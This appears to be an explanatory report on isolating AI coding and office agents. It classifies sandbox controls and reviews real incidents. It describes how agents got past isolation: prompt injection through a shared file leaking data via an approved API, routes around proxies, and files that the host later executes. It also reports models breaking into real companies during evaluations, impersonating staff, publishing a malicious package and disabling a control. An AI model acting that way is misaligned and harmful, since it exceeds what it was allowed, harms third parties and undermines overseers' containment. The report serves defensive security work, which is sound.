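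Other parts of the paper are out of date. Babcock and colleagues thought that hiding the sandbox's design would work better for AI than it does elsewhere in security, since researchers control everything the system learns from. Developers now train models on huge amounts of public text, presumably including the manuals of the sandboxes they run in, and Codex's prompt describes its sandbox. They also worried about graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. Most agents avoid that problem because their models run outside the sandbox, but agents whose job is to train models still face it.

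Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no existing sandboxing tools had been designed with AI in mind, and that almost nobody had worked on keeping an AI from hacking its way to the internet. Research has grown quickly but unevenly since then.

### What the research on coding agents still lacks

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers on the subject into 17 categories. All were published since 2023, 31 of them in 2025 or 2026. Five propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose finer control over their permissions. Only one deals mainly with egress control, and two with how an agent gets credentials and passes them on. Egress control and credential handling are the needs that set an agent apart from a cloud customer, so the research seems thinnest where older security models help least. But the counts are rough. Rashidi put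 each paper in only one category and warns that a category with a single paper may reflect an incomplete search.

I found no paper that compared isolation and permission systems on the same attacks. An operator therefore can't tell from this research whether a stronger VM or tighter permissions would prevent more harm, or how much using both would add.

Tests against real configurations are also rare, and the results are poor. Many operators give their agents a denylist, a list of commands the agent must not run. Rashidi highlights a study that collected 1,709 of these lists from GitHub and had a language model look for other commands with the same effect. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. None of the surveyed papers on isolation or permissions had tested its own defence against those workarounds.

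Agents are also vulnerable to timing attacks, because they often check something once and keep relying on the result after the thing they checked has changed. One group of papers studies this flaw for files and web pages, and another studies it for tools that an agent approves when it first connects to them, but the two groups don't cite each other. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 had the flaw and could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. Firecracker treats the guest as untrusted throughout, so it has no equivalent moment to attack.

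Permissions also do little to stop an agent from doing more than anyone asked. In one benchmark that Rashidi cites, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but without that statement the rate rose to 17.1%. The agent may have had permission for all of those actions, and none of the permission systems in the survey was built to stop an agent from taking an allowed action at the wrong time.

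Every enforcement system that Rashidi reviewed depends on correctly written rules. None of the 39 papers measures how often people get the rules wrong, although insecure configuration made up a third of Edwards and Freeman's 2019 catalogue. A cloud provider can have specialists write one configuration and use it on every server, but an agent's operator may be a single developer who widens the permissions to get a job finished.

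## Which isolation guarantees assume the attacker must first get in?

Some security controls stop mattering as soon as hostile code runs in the sandbox. Others last until that code gains root, the administrator account that can change almost anything on its own system. Others keep working even then, because something outside the sandbox enforces them. An operator deciding what protects the host from an agent needs to know which kind each control is:

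- An **entry control** makes it harder for an outsider to gain a foothold.
- An **inside control** restricts code in the sandbox, but an attacker with root there can switch it off.
- An **outside control** restricts code in the sandbox, and root there is not enough to switch it off.

Controls with the same name can be of different kinds. A firewall is an entry control when it blocks incoming connections. When it blocks outgoing ones, it is an inside control if the sandbox's own kernel applies the rules and an outside control if the host does.

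### Controls that only guard the entrance

An inbound firewall blocks connections from outsiders, but it lets an agent's commands through because they arrive over a channel the operator set up. A login page doesn't stop the agent either, because the operator has already given it a shell. Patching a public web server closes a common way in for outsiders, but an agent can run code without exploiting a web server.

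Image scanning is mostly an entry control too. An image is the bundle of files from which a container starts, and a scanner compares the software in it with lists of known flaws. For example, a flawed library for resizing photos could let an outsider run code by uploading a malformed picture. The agent can already run code, and it can install the flawed library after the scan. A scan still helps against an agent if it finds a password left in the image, or a flawed program that would give the agent root.

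Some teams build container images without a shell, which leaves an intruder who takes over the web server with few tools for continuing the attack. A coding agent needs a shell and usually a package installer, so its operator has to put those tools back.

Official guidance mixes entry controls with measures that assume the attacker is already inside. NCC Group's *NSA CISA Kubernetes Security Guidance* lists seven main recommendations from the US National Security Agency and CISA for securing Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Scanning containers and requiring strong authentication mainly keep attackers out. Running containers with the least privileges possible and separating networks limit the damage an attacker can do after getting in. An operator who adopts only the entry controls could be well protected against outsiders but have little protection against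 an agent that starts inside the sandbox.

Entry controls can still protect other machines, even though they can't keep an agent out of the sandbox it starts in. The agent is an outsider to those machines, so a login on the company's database will stop it unless it has a password or finds a flaw.

### Controls that last until the agent gains root

In a VM, the guest kernel enforces most of the rules on programs, including who may read a file, which system calls a program may make and which connections the guest's firewall allows. An attacker with root can normally change those rules. On an ordinary Linux system, it can also load new code into the kernel and so control the software that enforces them.

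To gain root, an agent running as an ordinary user needs a flaw in the kernel or in a program that runs with administrator rights. Anthropic's guide for operators, *Securely deploying AI agents*, gives an example of a hardened container that runs the agent as an ordinary user and blocks it from gaining rights through such programs.

Other operators give the agent root from the start. Docker, the container software company, makes a sandbox product for agents in which each sandbox is a VM and the agent can act as root inside it. Docker writes in its documentation, "The hypervisor boundary is the isolation control, not in-VM privilege separation." This lets the agent install whatever it needs and gives up only a little protection for the host. But root can send malformed requests straight to the VM's virtual devices, whereas an ordinary user usually has to get past the guest kernel first. Controls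 inside the VM are therefore worth having as an extra obstacle in front of the hypervisor, though they can't replace it.

Some apparent controls fail even when the attacker doesn't have root. Operators often use a standard setting to direct programs' web traffic through a proxy, which can refuse unapproved destinations. Anthropic points out that most common tools follow the setting but some connect directly, including the built-in web function of Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript. Hostile code can do the same deliberately. Anthropic's hardened container has no network, only a local connection to a proxy on the host, so a program that ignores the setting can't reach anything.

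### Controls that hold after the agent gains root

Hypervisors and user-space kernels are outside controls because root in the sandbox carries no rights on the host. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* compares sandboxes by which parts of the system they share. Containers on one host share its networking code, file caches and memory allocator, so a bug in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects all of them. gVisor and microVMs move most of these complex components into the sandbox. The host then handles only simple requests, such as reading a block from a disk, and a simple interface has fewer places for a bug.

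A system-call filter can also be an outside control if the host applies it. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, by Anthropic's count, and root in the container can't remove it. Firecracker's jailer filter is stronger because an attacker reaches it only after breaking out of the guest, whereas a program in a plain container can try the permitted calls immediately.

Egress rules, which limit outgoing connections, belong outside the guest for the same reason. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, considers such limits mandatory for applications that use agents. One reason is data theft. Another is that an open connection could let an outside attacker control the machine remotely, probe its defences and try to reach other systems. The attacker behind a prompt injection could then work in the sandbox directly, without going through the model.

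Putting the proxy outside the sandbox isn't always enough. Anthropic warns that, by default, the proxy in its lightweight sandbox checks only the destination name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A program can sometimes give an approved name and connect somewhere else. The proxy keeps working even if the sandboxed code gains root in the sandbox, but it still relies on that code to report its destination accurately. Chrome's designers avoided this kind of mistake by not relying on what a renderer reports.

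Outside controls can also have bugs, and Famesystems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) relays a researcher's account of an OpenAI model leaving a VM three times. They can also slow programs down. According to Anthropic's guide, gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower in the worst cases. Compiling software involves opening many files, so this will slow some coding agents. Firecracker has less overhead than the reputation of VMs suggests. A microVM can start in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

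### The six mechanisms in Claude Cowork's VM

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a VM on the user's computer. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this VM. Two operate outside the guest and would still work if an agent gained root in it. The guest enforces the other four, and Anthropic kept those minimal because it relies on the outer layers for the rest.

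Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Cowork show roughly which protections still hold when the agent has root in the guest VM. The hypervisor separates the VM from the host, which shares only the folders the user selects and keeps the user's credentials in its keychain. Root in the guest doesn't let the agent open other folders on the host or read that keychain. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists three protections that the VM itself enforces: filtering of outgoing network traffic, restrictions on system calls, and separate users for separate sessions. An agent with root in the guest could presumably remove any of the three that depend on the guest kernel.

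If an agent gained root and removed the restrictions inside the VM, the hypervisor would still protect the rest of the user's computer. The files in the shared folder might not be safe, because the agent can already read them and the filter that limited where it could send them would be gone. Protecting those files would then require another filter outside the VM to check the traffic.

After a disclosure that files could leak through an approved destination, Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that allows requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the VM's own session token. Anthropic explains that its servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a proxy on the user's computer, just outside the VM, could probably identify requests from the VM and would be harder for the agent to disable.

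Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the VM and now runs it directly on the user's computer, where it reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plugin servers. A permission system in the application limits those actions. The hypervisor now contains only shell commands and code that Claude writes. Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal because the VM still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for kernel exploits, which have to run as code, but a hijacked agent can misuse a file tool without running any code in the VM.

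The strong boundary also makes attacks harder for defenders to detect. Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors a computer for signs of an attack, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's VM. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Installing the detection software inside the VM would restore live monitoring, but the software would then be an inside control, and an attacker with root could turn it off or falsify its reports.

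### Why a container alone counts as a weak boundary

A plain container is a borderline case. An agent with root in the container can't switch off the container's restrictions, because the host's kernel enforces them. But the container shares that kernel, so an agent that takes it over through a single bug defeats all the restrictions at once.

Anthropic's hardened container has about a dozen settings that, among other things, remove administrator powers, make the file system read-only and cap the number of processes. They are worth using because they leave the agent much less of the kernel to attack. But they are not a dozen independent layers, since almost all of them depend on the same kernel. Anthropic rates container isolation as dependent on the setup, and gVisor and VM isolation as excellent with the correct setup.

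The largest companies that run AI models for customers typically use microVMs such as Firecracker or user-space kernels such as gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues. Much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers instead, for speed and compatibility.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published interim advice on agents, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes its scale for isolating an agent's computing, which runs from no isolation, with the agent beside other workloads, to dedicated hardware. A second scale, for networks, runs from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model hosted locally.

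The interim advice assumes that the agent is already running and may attack its surroundings. It warns that agents could find and exploit weak configurations or flaws in the controls around them. It recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks, so a container alone would not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the same assumption in *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers higher-risk tests of AI systems that can run code or have tools, credentials or network access.

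Container specialists and vendors have given similar warnings for years. Aqua Security's *Container isolation* quotes Google's statement that "a container isn't a strong security boundary" and a Red Hat engineer's slogan, "containers do not contain." Aqua benefits from this warning because it sells container security products, but Google and Red Hat sell containers too. According to Help Net Security's *Containers are just processes*, namespaces divide up a kernel's resources so that programs don't interfere with each other, and people mistook this for protection against programs that attack the kernel. Microsoft itself says that process-based containers on Windows are not a security barrier, according to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), which comments on guidance from the payment-card industry.

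That card-industry guidance suggests hypervisor isolation or a dedicated sandbox for workloads an operator has identified as high-risk. Most companies would have looked for these among programs that strangers can reach. An agent that chooses what code to run should also count as high-risk, even if no stranger can connect to it.

### Assumptions that are harder to notice

Some defaults are safe only if the code in the sandbox is well behaved. Lists of entry controls rarely include them, because people don't think of them as keeping attackers out.

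In Docker's default configuration, root in a container has the same user number as root on the host, and only the container's other restrictions limit what it can do. iVision's *Most important container security setting* compares Docker's approach with that of LXC, an older container project. Docker's advice concentrates on not running programs as root. The LXC project considers only whether root in the container is also root on the host. If it is, the project calls the container privileged and says that preventing an escape depends entirely on filters, removed powers and similar restrictions.

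Docker's advice suits a web server, which seldom needs root after it starts. A coding agent often needs root to install packages, so the operator may soon override the advice. LXC's approach fits agents better, because the agent can be root inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Docker offers this too, but the operator has to turn it on. LXC describes such containers as safe by design, which overstates their safety, because they still share the host's kernel and are exposed to its bugs.

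By default, Kubernetes puts a token in every pod, which programs there can use to send requests to the system that controls the cluster. An agent in the pod can simply read the token from a file, whereas an outsider must first exploit the application. The agent can then do whatever the account behind the token is permitted to do. Several pods may share one account, so the agent can also gain permissions that somebody added for a deployment tool. Four of the 18 tasks that Marchand and colleagues built concern the Kubernetes layer, including exposed secrets and ways around the control system.

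**Trusted internal networks.** The UK government's *Cloud Security Guidance Separation*, an older document, advises that security controls in a private cloud normally don't need high levels of assurance unless the customer has particularly challenging requirements. The reasoning seems to be that everyone in a private cloud works for the same organisation. An AI agent also works for the organisation, but it may follow instructions from a web page written by an outsider.

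Teams that trust their internal network tend to leave internal services with weak logins or none, and even specialists do this. While building their benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended ways out of the container, two of which used default login details on the VM around it. They had meant the models to exploit planted flaws and had not expected them to try logging in to the VM. They replaced the default keys and turned off password logins. A package server shared by many sandboxes is another internal service that its owners may trust too much, and one failed in OpenAI's incident of July 2026.

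Suppose a web server and a nightly reporting job share a database password, and the password allows changes to records because the web server needs to make them. An outsider must break into one of them to get the password. If the operator hands the reporting job to an agent, the agent already has the password and can change records, although a report only needs to read them. Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs and credentials that expire as soon as is practical.

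Operators also share credentials with the agent by accident. Making a project folder read-only stops the agent from changing the files, but it can still read them, and Anthropic warns that settings files in such folders often contain passwords and access keys.

Side-channel attacks extract secrets from shared hardware, for example by timing how quickly a processor's cache responds after another program has used it. The attacker's code has to run on the same physical machine as the victim's. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) studied how hard it was to get onto a target's machine in Amazon's cloud, where customers couldn't choose their machine. They rented VMs and used clues such as network addresses and response times to tell whether one shared a machine with a target. Renting many VMs got them onto the same machine as 8.4% of their targets. Launching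 VMs soon after the target started raised the chance to about 40%, for a few dollars.

An agent does not need to find a way onto a machine that holds something worth stealing if its operator already runs it there. This is normal on a developer's laptop, which also runs the browser and the password manager. Such an agent is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely to share a machine with its target as the 2009 attackers were using their better method, and 1/0.084 ≈ 12 times as likely as they were using their cruder one.

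This helps the attacker but doesn't guarantee success, because the rest of a side-channel attack is slow and sensitive to noise. The container-escape benchmark provides no evidence on how well models would carry it out. As with Lampson's covert channels, the risk is greatest for short secrets such as encryption keys, and a hypervisor alone doesn't remove that risk.

### How severity scores count the foothold

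The assumption that attackers must first get in also affects which flaws an operator fixes first. Many security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a base score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

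Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 when the loss is high, so the highest possible impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87.

Some flaws are easy to exploit and don't need a user to click on anything. One such flaw, in the Linux kernel, might give complete control of the machine to anyone who can already run programs there as an ordinary user. Another, in a network service, might give the same control to anyone who can send the service a message.

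| Part of the score | Kernel flaw | Network flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.55 (local) | 0.85 (network) |
| Attack complexity | 0.77 (low) | 0.77 (low) |
| Privileges required | 0.62 (low) | 0.85 (none) |
| User interaction | 0.85 (none) | 0.85 (none) |
| Exploitability | 1.83 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Base score | 7.8 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |

The scores differ only because of the attack vector and the privileges required. The kernel flaw scores two points lower because its attacker needs local access and an account. The lower score makes sense for an ordinary server, where few attackers gain that foothold, but an agent in a container on the host has local access and an account from the start of the job.

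Suppose a company fixes critical flaws within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Its agent hosts could then run with the kernel flaw for an extra 15 days. During that time, any hostile agent could use the flaw to escape if its container let it reach the flawed code. The company would fix the network flaw first even if nobody could exploit it because the service was switched off on those hosts.

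CVSS scores can be adjusted for an agent that starts inside the sandbox. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns in its user guide that the base score measures severity, not risk. CVSS also has environmental metrics, which let a company replace the standard values with ones that describe its own machines. If an analyst changes the kernel flaw's attack vector to "network" and its required privileges to "none", because the agent already has the access it needs, the score rises to 9.8.

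An analyst might object that "network" is the wrong label because the agent attacks locally. A more literal correction is to keep the "local" label and record that the damage crosses a security boundary, from the container to the host. CVSS uses a slightly different formula for that case, which gives the kernel flaw a score of 8.8. Conversely, if the flawed network service accepts connections only from programs on the host itself, changing its attack vector to "local" lowers its score from 9.8 to 8.4, below the kernel flaw's.

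The scoring system can describe an agent host correctly, but only if someone adjusts the score. The published score for a flaw is usually the base score, and the right adjustment differs between a web server and a machine that runs agents. A company that sorts its patch queue by base score alone will keep underrating local flaws on agent hosts. The two adjustments above also produce different scores, and a score of 8.8 would still leave the kernel flaw in the slower queue.

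### The controls in one table

The table assumes that the agent is hostile and can already run code in the sandbox. "Inside" and "outside" refer to that sandbox.

| Control | Kind | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound firewall | Entry | The agent doesn't need to connect from outside |
| Login to the sandbox | Entry | The operator has already opened a shell |
| Patches for public services | Entry | The agent can run code without exploiting a service |
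| Image scanning | Mostly entry | The agent can install flawed software later, though a scan may find secrets or routes to root |
| Image without a shell | Entry | The operator has to restore the tools for the agent to work |
| Ordinary user account in a VM | Inside | A flaw that gives root in the guest removes the limit |
| System-call filter applied by the guest kernel | Inside | An attacker who controls that kernel controls the filter |
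| Firewall, proxy or monitoring within the guest | Inside | Root can change it or turn it off |
| Container restrictions applied by the host kernel | Outside, but weak alone | Root in the container can't remove them, but one kernel bug can defeat them all |
| Mapping container root to an ordinary host user | Outside | Root in the container has few rights on the host, though both share a kernel |
| User-space kernel | Outside | The agent must break it before attacking the host kernel directly |
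| Hypervisor | Outside | Control of the guest kernel gives no rights on the host |
| Host's system-call filter around a microVM process | Outside | It still restricts an attacker who has broken out of the guest |
| Egress rules enforced beyond the guest | Outside | Root in the guest can't change them, though approved destinations stay open |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Outside | Root in the guest can't read them, though it may be able to use whatever they unlock |

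## What can an agent do with the access it was given?

An agent can do serious harm without escaping the sandbox. If its operator lets it read customer records and send email, it can email the records to a stranger while the hypervisor, the system-call filter and the file permissions all work as designed. Post-compromise models, which assume the attacker has a foothold, mostly cover what the attacker can reach from there. Insider-threat models also cover the damage an attacker can do with the access it already has.

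### The insider-threat model

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insiders since the early 2000s. It defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets to use that access, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could harm the organisation.

The definition doesn't require an exploit or even bad intent. It covers a clerk who emails the payroll to the wrong address as well as one who sells it. An agent fits the definition well, except that it isn't a person. Its operator authorised its access, and the harm counts whether it came from a malicious user, an injected instruction or the model's own bad judgement.

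Employers' main defences are to vet people before hiring them, to give each person only the access the job needs (least privilege), and to split sensitive tasks between people (separation of duties). They also compare behaviour with a normal baseline and deter misuse with the threat of dismissal or prosecution.

A stronger sandbox does little against this kind of harm. Let m be the chance that a hostile agent can do what it wants with its authorised access alone, and let b again be the chance that it escapes. If an escape would give the agent whatever it lacked, then

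P(harm, given a hostile agent) = m + (1 − m) × b

Suppose m is 30% and b is 2%. The chance of harm is then 31.4%. A stronger sandbox that cuts b to a tenth of its value lowers the chance of harm only to 30.1%, while halving m lowers it to 16.7%.

### Leaks through permitted channels

Claude Cowork's VM can contact only approved addresses. Anthropic's own API is one of them because the product can't work without it. A third party disclosed a way to get files out through that API. According to Anthropic, the attack started with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address.

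Anthropic used to think of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account. Other common entries probably have the same problem. An agent can download a library from a site that hosts code, but anyone with an account can usually upload files there too.

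The session-token check that Anthropic then added closes this leak, but it works only for Anthropic's API. An operator would need a different check for every other approved site that accepts uploads.

In Anthropic's red-team exercise of February 2026, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address that nobody had approved in 24 of 25 tries. Every try used the same prompt, so the success rate (95% confidence interval about 80% to 99.9%) applies only to that prompt and doesn't show how often such prompts work in general.

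The result differs sharply from the 0.1% success rate of single prompt injections on Anthropic's benchmark, probably mainly because injection defences check for instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The two figures may also come from different models. Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. A careful contractor might have questioned a step that sends cloud credentials to an unfamiliar address, but many would not.

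Anthropic believes only the environment could reliably have stopped this leak, either by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing request. A plain list of approved addresses would have stopped this leak, although such a list failed in the Cowork case. Keeping secrets out of reach works against both kinds of leak, but an agent can't work on files it can't read.

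After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that the host runs later

A coding agent's sandbox normally lets it write anywhere in the project folder. The user's code editor, its extensions and other tools read the same folder from outside the sandbox, and some of them run what they find there. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for agents on developers' computers.

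In four of the seven cases, the agent changed a file the sandbox let it change, and the change later caused a program outside the sandbox to execute something. The files were editor task settings, a configuration for automatic commands, Git metadata and a project's Python interpreter. The other three cases involved a macOS sandbox profile that allowed everything it didn't list, a command approved by name although its options could make it do much more, and a powerful background service the agent could contact.

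Whether the four file cases count as escapes depends partly on the definition. The agent wrote only where it was allowed to, but code it had influenced ran on the host without the sandbox's restrictions, which is what the sandbox was meant to prevent. The change can also take effect after the job has ended, so shutting down the agent doesn't make the folder safe.

Cohen and colleagues report that the vendors have fixed five of the seven flaws. Three of the fixes have advisory numbers, and two were still waiting for an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of the advisories covers the background-service flaw, which affected products from three companies, so it is weak evidence that all three have fixed it. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because the flaws were difficult to exploit. The victim would have to fall for social engineering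 or trust a repository containing hidden instructions.

Google's reasoning is fair for one user on one day, but trusting an unfamiliar repository isn't a rare mistake. Anthropic says the average Claude Code user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. A model that misbehaves on its own also wouldn't need a malicious repository.

Pillar has a commercial interest in concluding that a sandbox isn't enough. Its claim that an agent able to write other programs' inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place" goes too far, because the sandbox still kept the agent out of the rest of the disk. Much of the repair is straightforward in principle. An operator can deny writes to settings files that trigger execution, or require a person to approve them. Identifying those files is harder, since every new editor extension can add another.

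### Evaluations with an open internet connection

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026 for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

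All of the incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompt also didn't say which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

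| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there | How it interpreted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, then couldn't abort the task | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's details | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account in at least one run | As a real company that was in scope |
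| Claude Mythos 5 | Instructions in the exercise named a Python package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 systems, and used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database | As a simulation |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application | As a replica of the internet, until it decided the target was real and stopped |

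None of this took advanced hacking. The models in the first three incidents exploited basic security flaws, such as weak passwords and services that didn't require a login. Mythos 5 was persistent, though. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for the phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one.

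In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had been told they were offline, so Anthropic said they could "arguably reasonably" mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

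The new assessment used resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

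Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, that it lacked permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing the business was years old. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model already knew the company was real, and had wrongly assumed it had permission.

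Resampling also weakened the most encouraging finding from July, that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. When researchers restarted that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

### The agents that reached Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would do unauthorised things when their task was impossible. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's real website for the answers. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

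TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives a fuller account. On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrator passwords and the benchmark's private logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its employees. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had placed on the site. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

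The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy and got back to the original. The researchers' first barrier redirected the site's name but not its numerical address. When the researchers blocked the addresses the agents had used, an agent found another. They then added a proxy that refused direct connections, but an agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service. The agents also shared methods through a common cache of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had used a package server in July.

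Epoch AI agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its site received more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy. In other runs with no network, agents tried to switch off a fake control that appeared to be blocking their connection. They disabled it in all three runs that finished. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

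Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its standard safeguards on, but Epoch AI has not verified that. Trajectory Labs says in Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* that it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It also admits that it lacked Epoch AI's permission for the first test and should have had more safeguards. An impossible task with orders never to stop is a harsh test, so the numbers of requests are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. But real users do give agents impossible tasks by accident, and the early Opus 4.6 was in a similar position when it couldn't abort its exercise.

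### Misconfiguration or escape skill?

Incidents at four AI companies involved Irregular's exercises. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) links the firm to Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures and to one of OpenAI's. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* adds Google, whose model got into three organisations' systems in May by guessing passwords and using publicly available credentials it had found. Meta said its case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

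The simplest explanation is therefore that one supplier left a connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* takes this view, placing the problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, supports it. One of its insider-threat exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database. Irregular explains that its engineers had invented a company name for the exercise that turned out to match a real domain.

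This correctly describes how the agents got out. The Irregular cases provide almost no evidence either way about whether a model can break a hypervisor, because no model had to. OpenAI's July incident is different because it involved an exploit of a previously unknown flaw.

The explanation works less well for what the agents did once they were out. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test in which the institute had given them internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. The Trajectory Labs agents got around barriers that the researchers had put up to keep them off the live site. The barriers were weak because each closed one route and left others open, and a rule that blocked everything by default would probably have stopped all three workarounds. But the agents still broke the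 rules by crossing an isolation boundary, even if doing so took more persistence than skill.

A low overall rate of incidents is also only limited reassurance, because the rate may be much higher when a task has no solution inside the permitted scope. The three incidents Anthropic found in July took place in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In most of the other runs, the model presumably had a target it could reach, or ran out of time before it looked elsewhere. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the software simulating the environment was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

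Misconfiguration is part of the risk that a sandbox fails, since someone will eventually leave a connection open. The damage then depends on what the agent does and how soon anyone notices. Security specialists told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that they were surprised the labs lacked the controls to see such behaviour in real time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a live monitor to intervene, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

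### How employers' defences work on an agent

Least privilege is easier to apply to an agent than to an employee. Employees accumulate permissions as they do many tasks over several years. An operator can give an agent only the permissions it needs for each job and withdraw them afterwards. For example, Cowork's VM gets a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

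Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that attacks on agents cause harm through combinations of authorised actions rather than through any single one. The Cowork leak fits this description, since reading the folder and calling Anthropic's API were both normal. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time will miss most of the danger. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190.

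**Separation of duties** assumes that two people are unlikely to go wrong together. A company may have one corrupt accountant among a thousand, but a thousand copies of one model share whatever weakness it has. If a malicious document fools a model with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the two models that have to approve an action, then

P(both fooled) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

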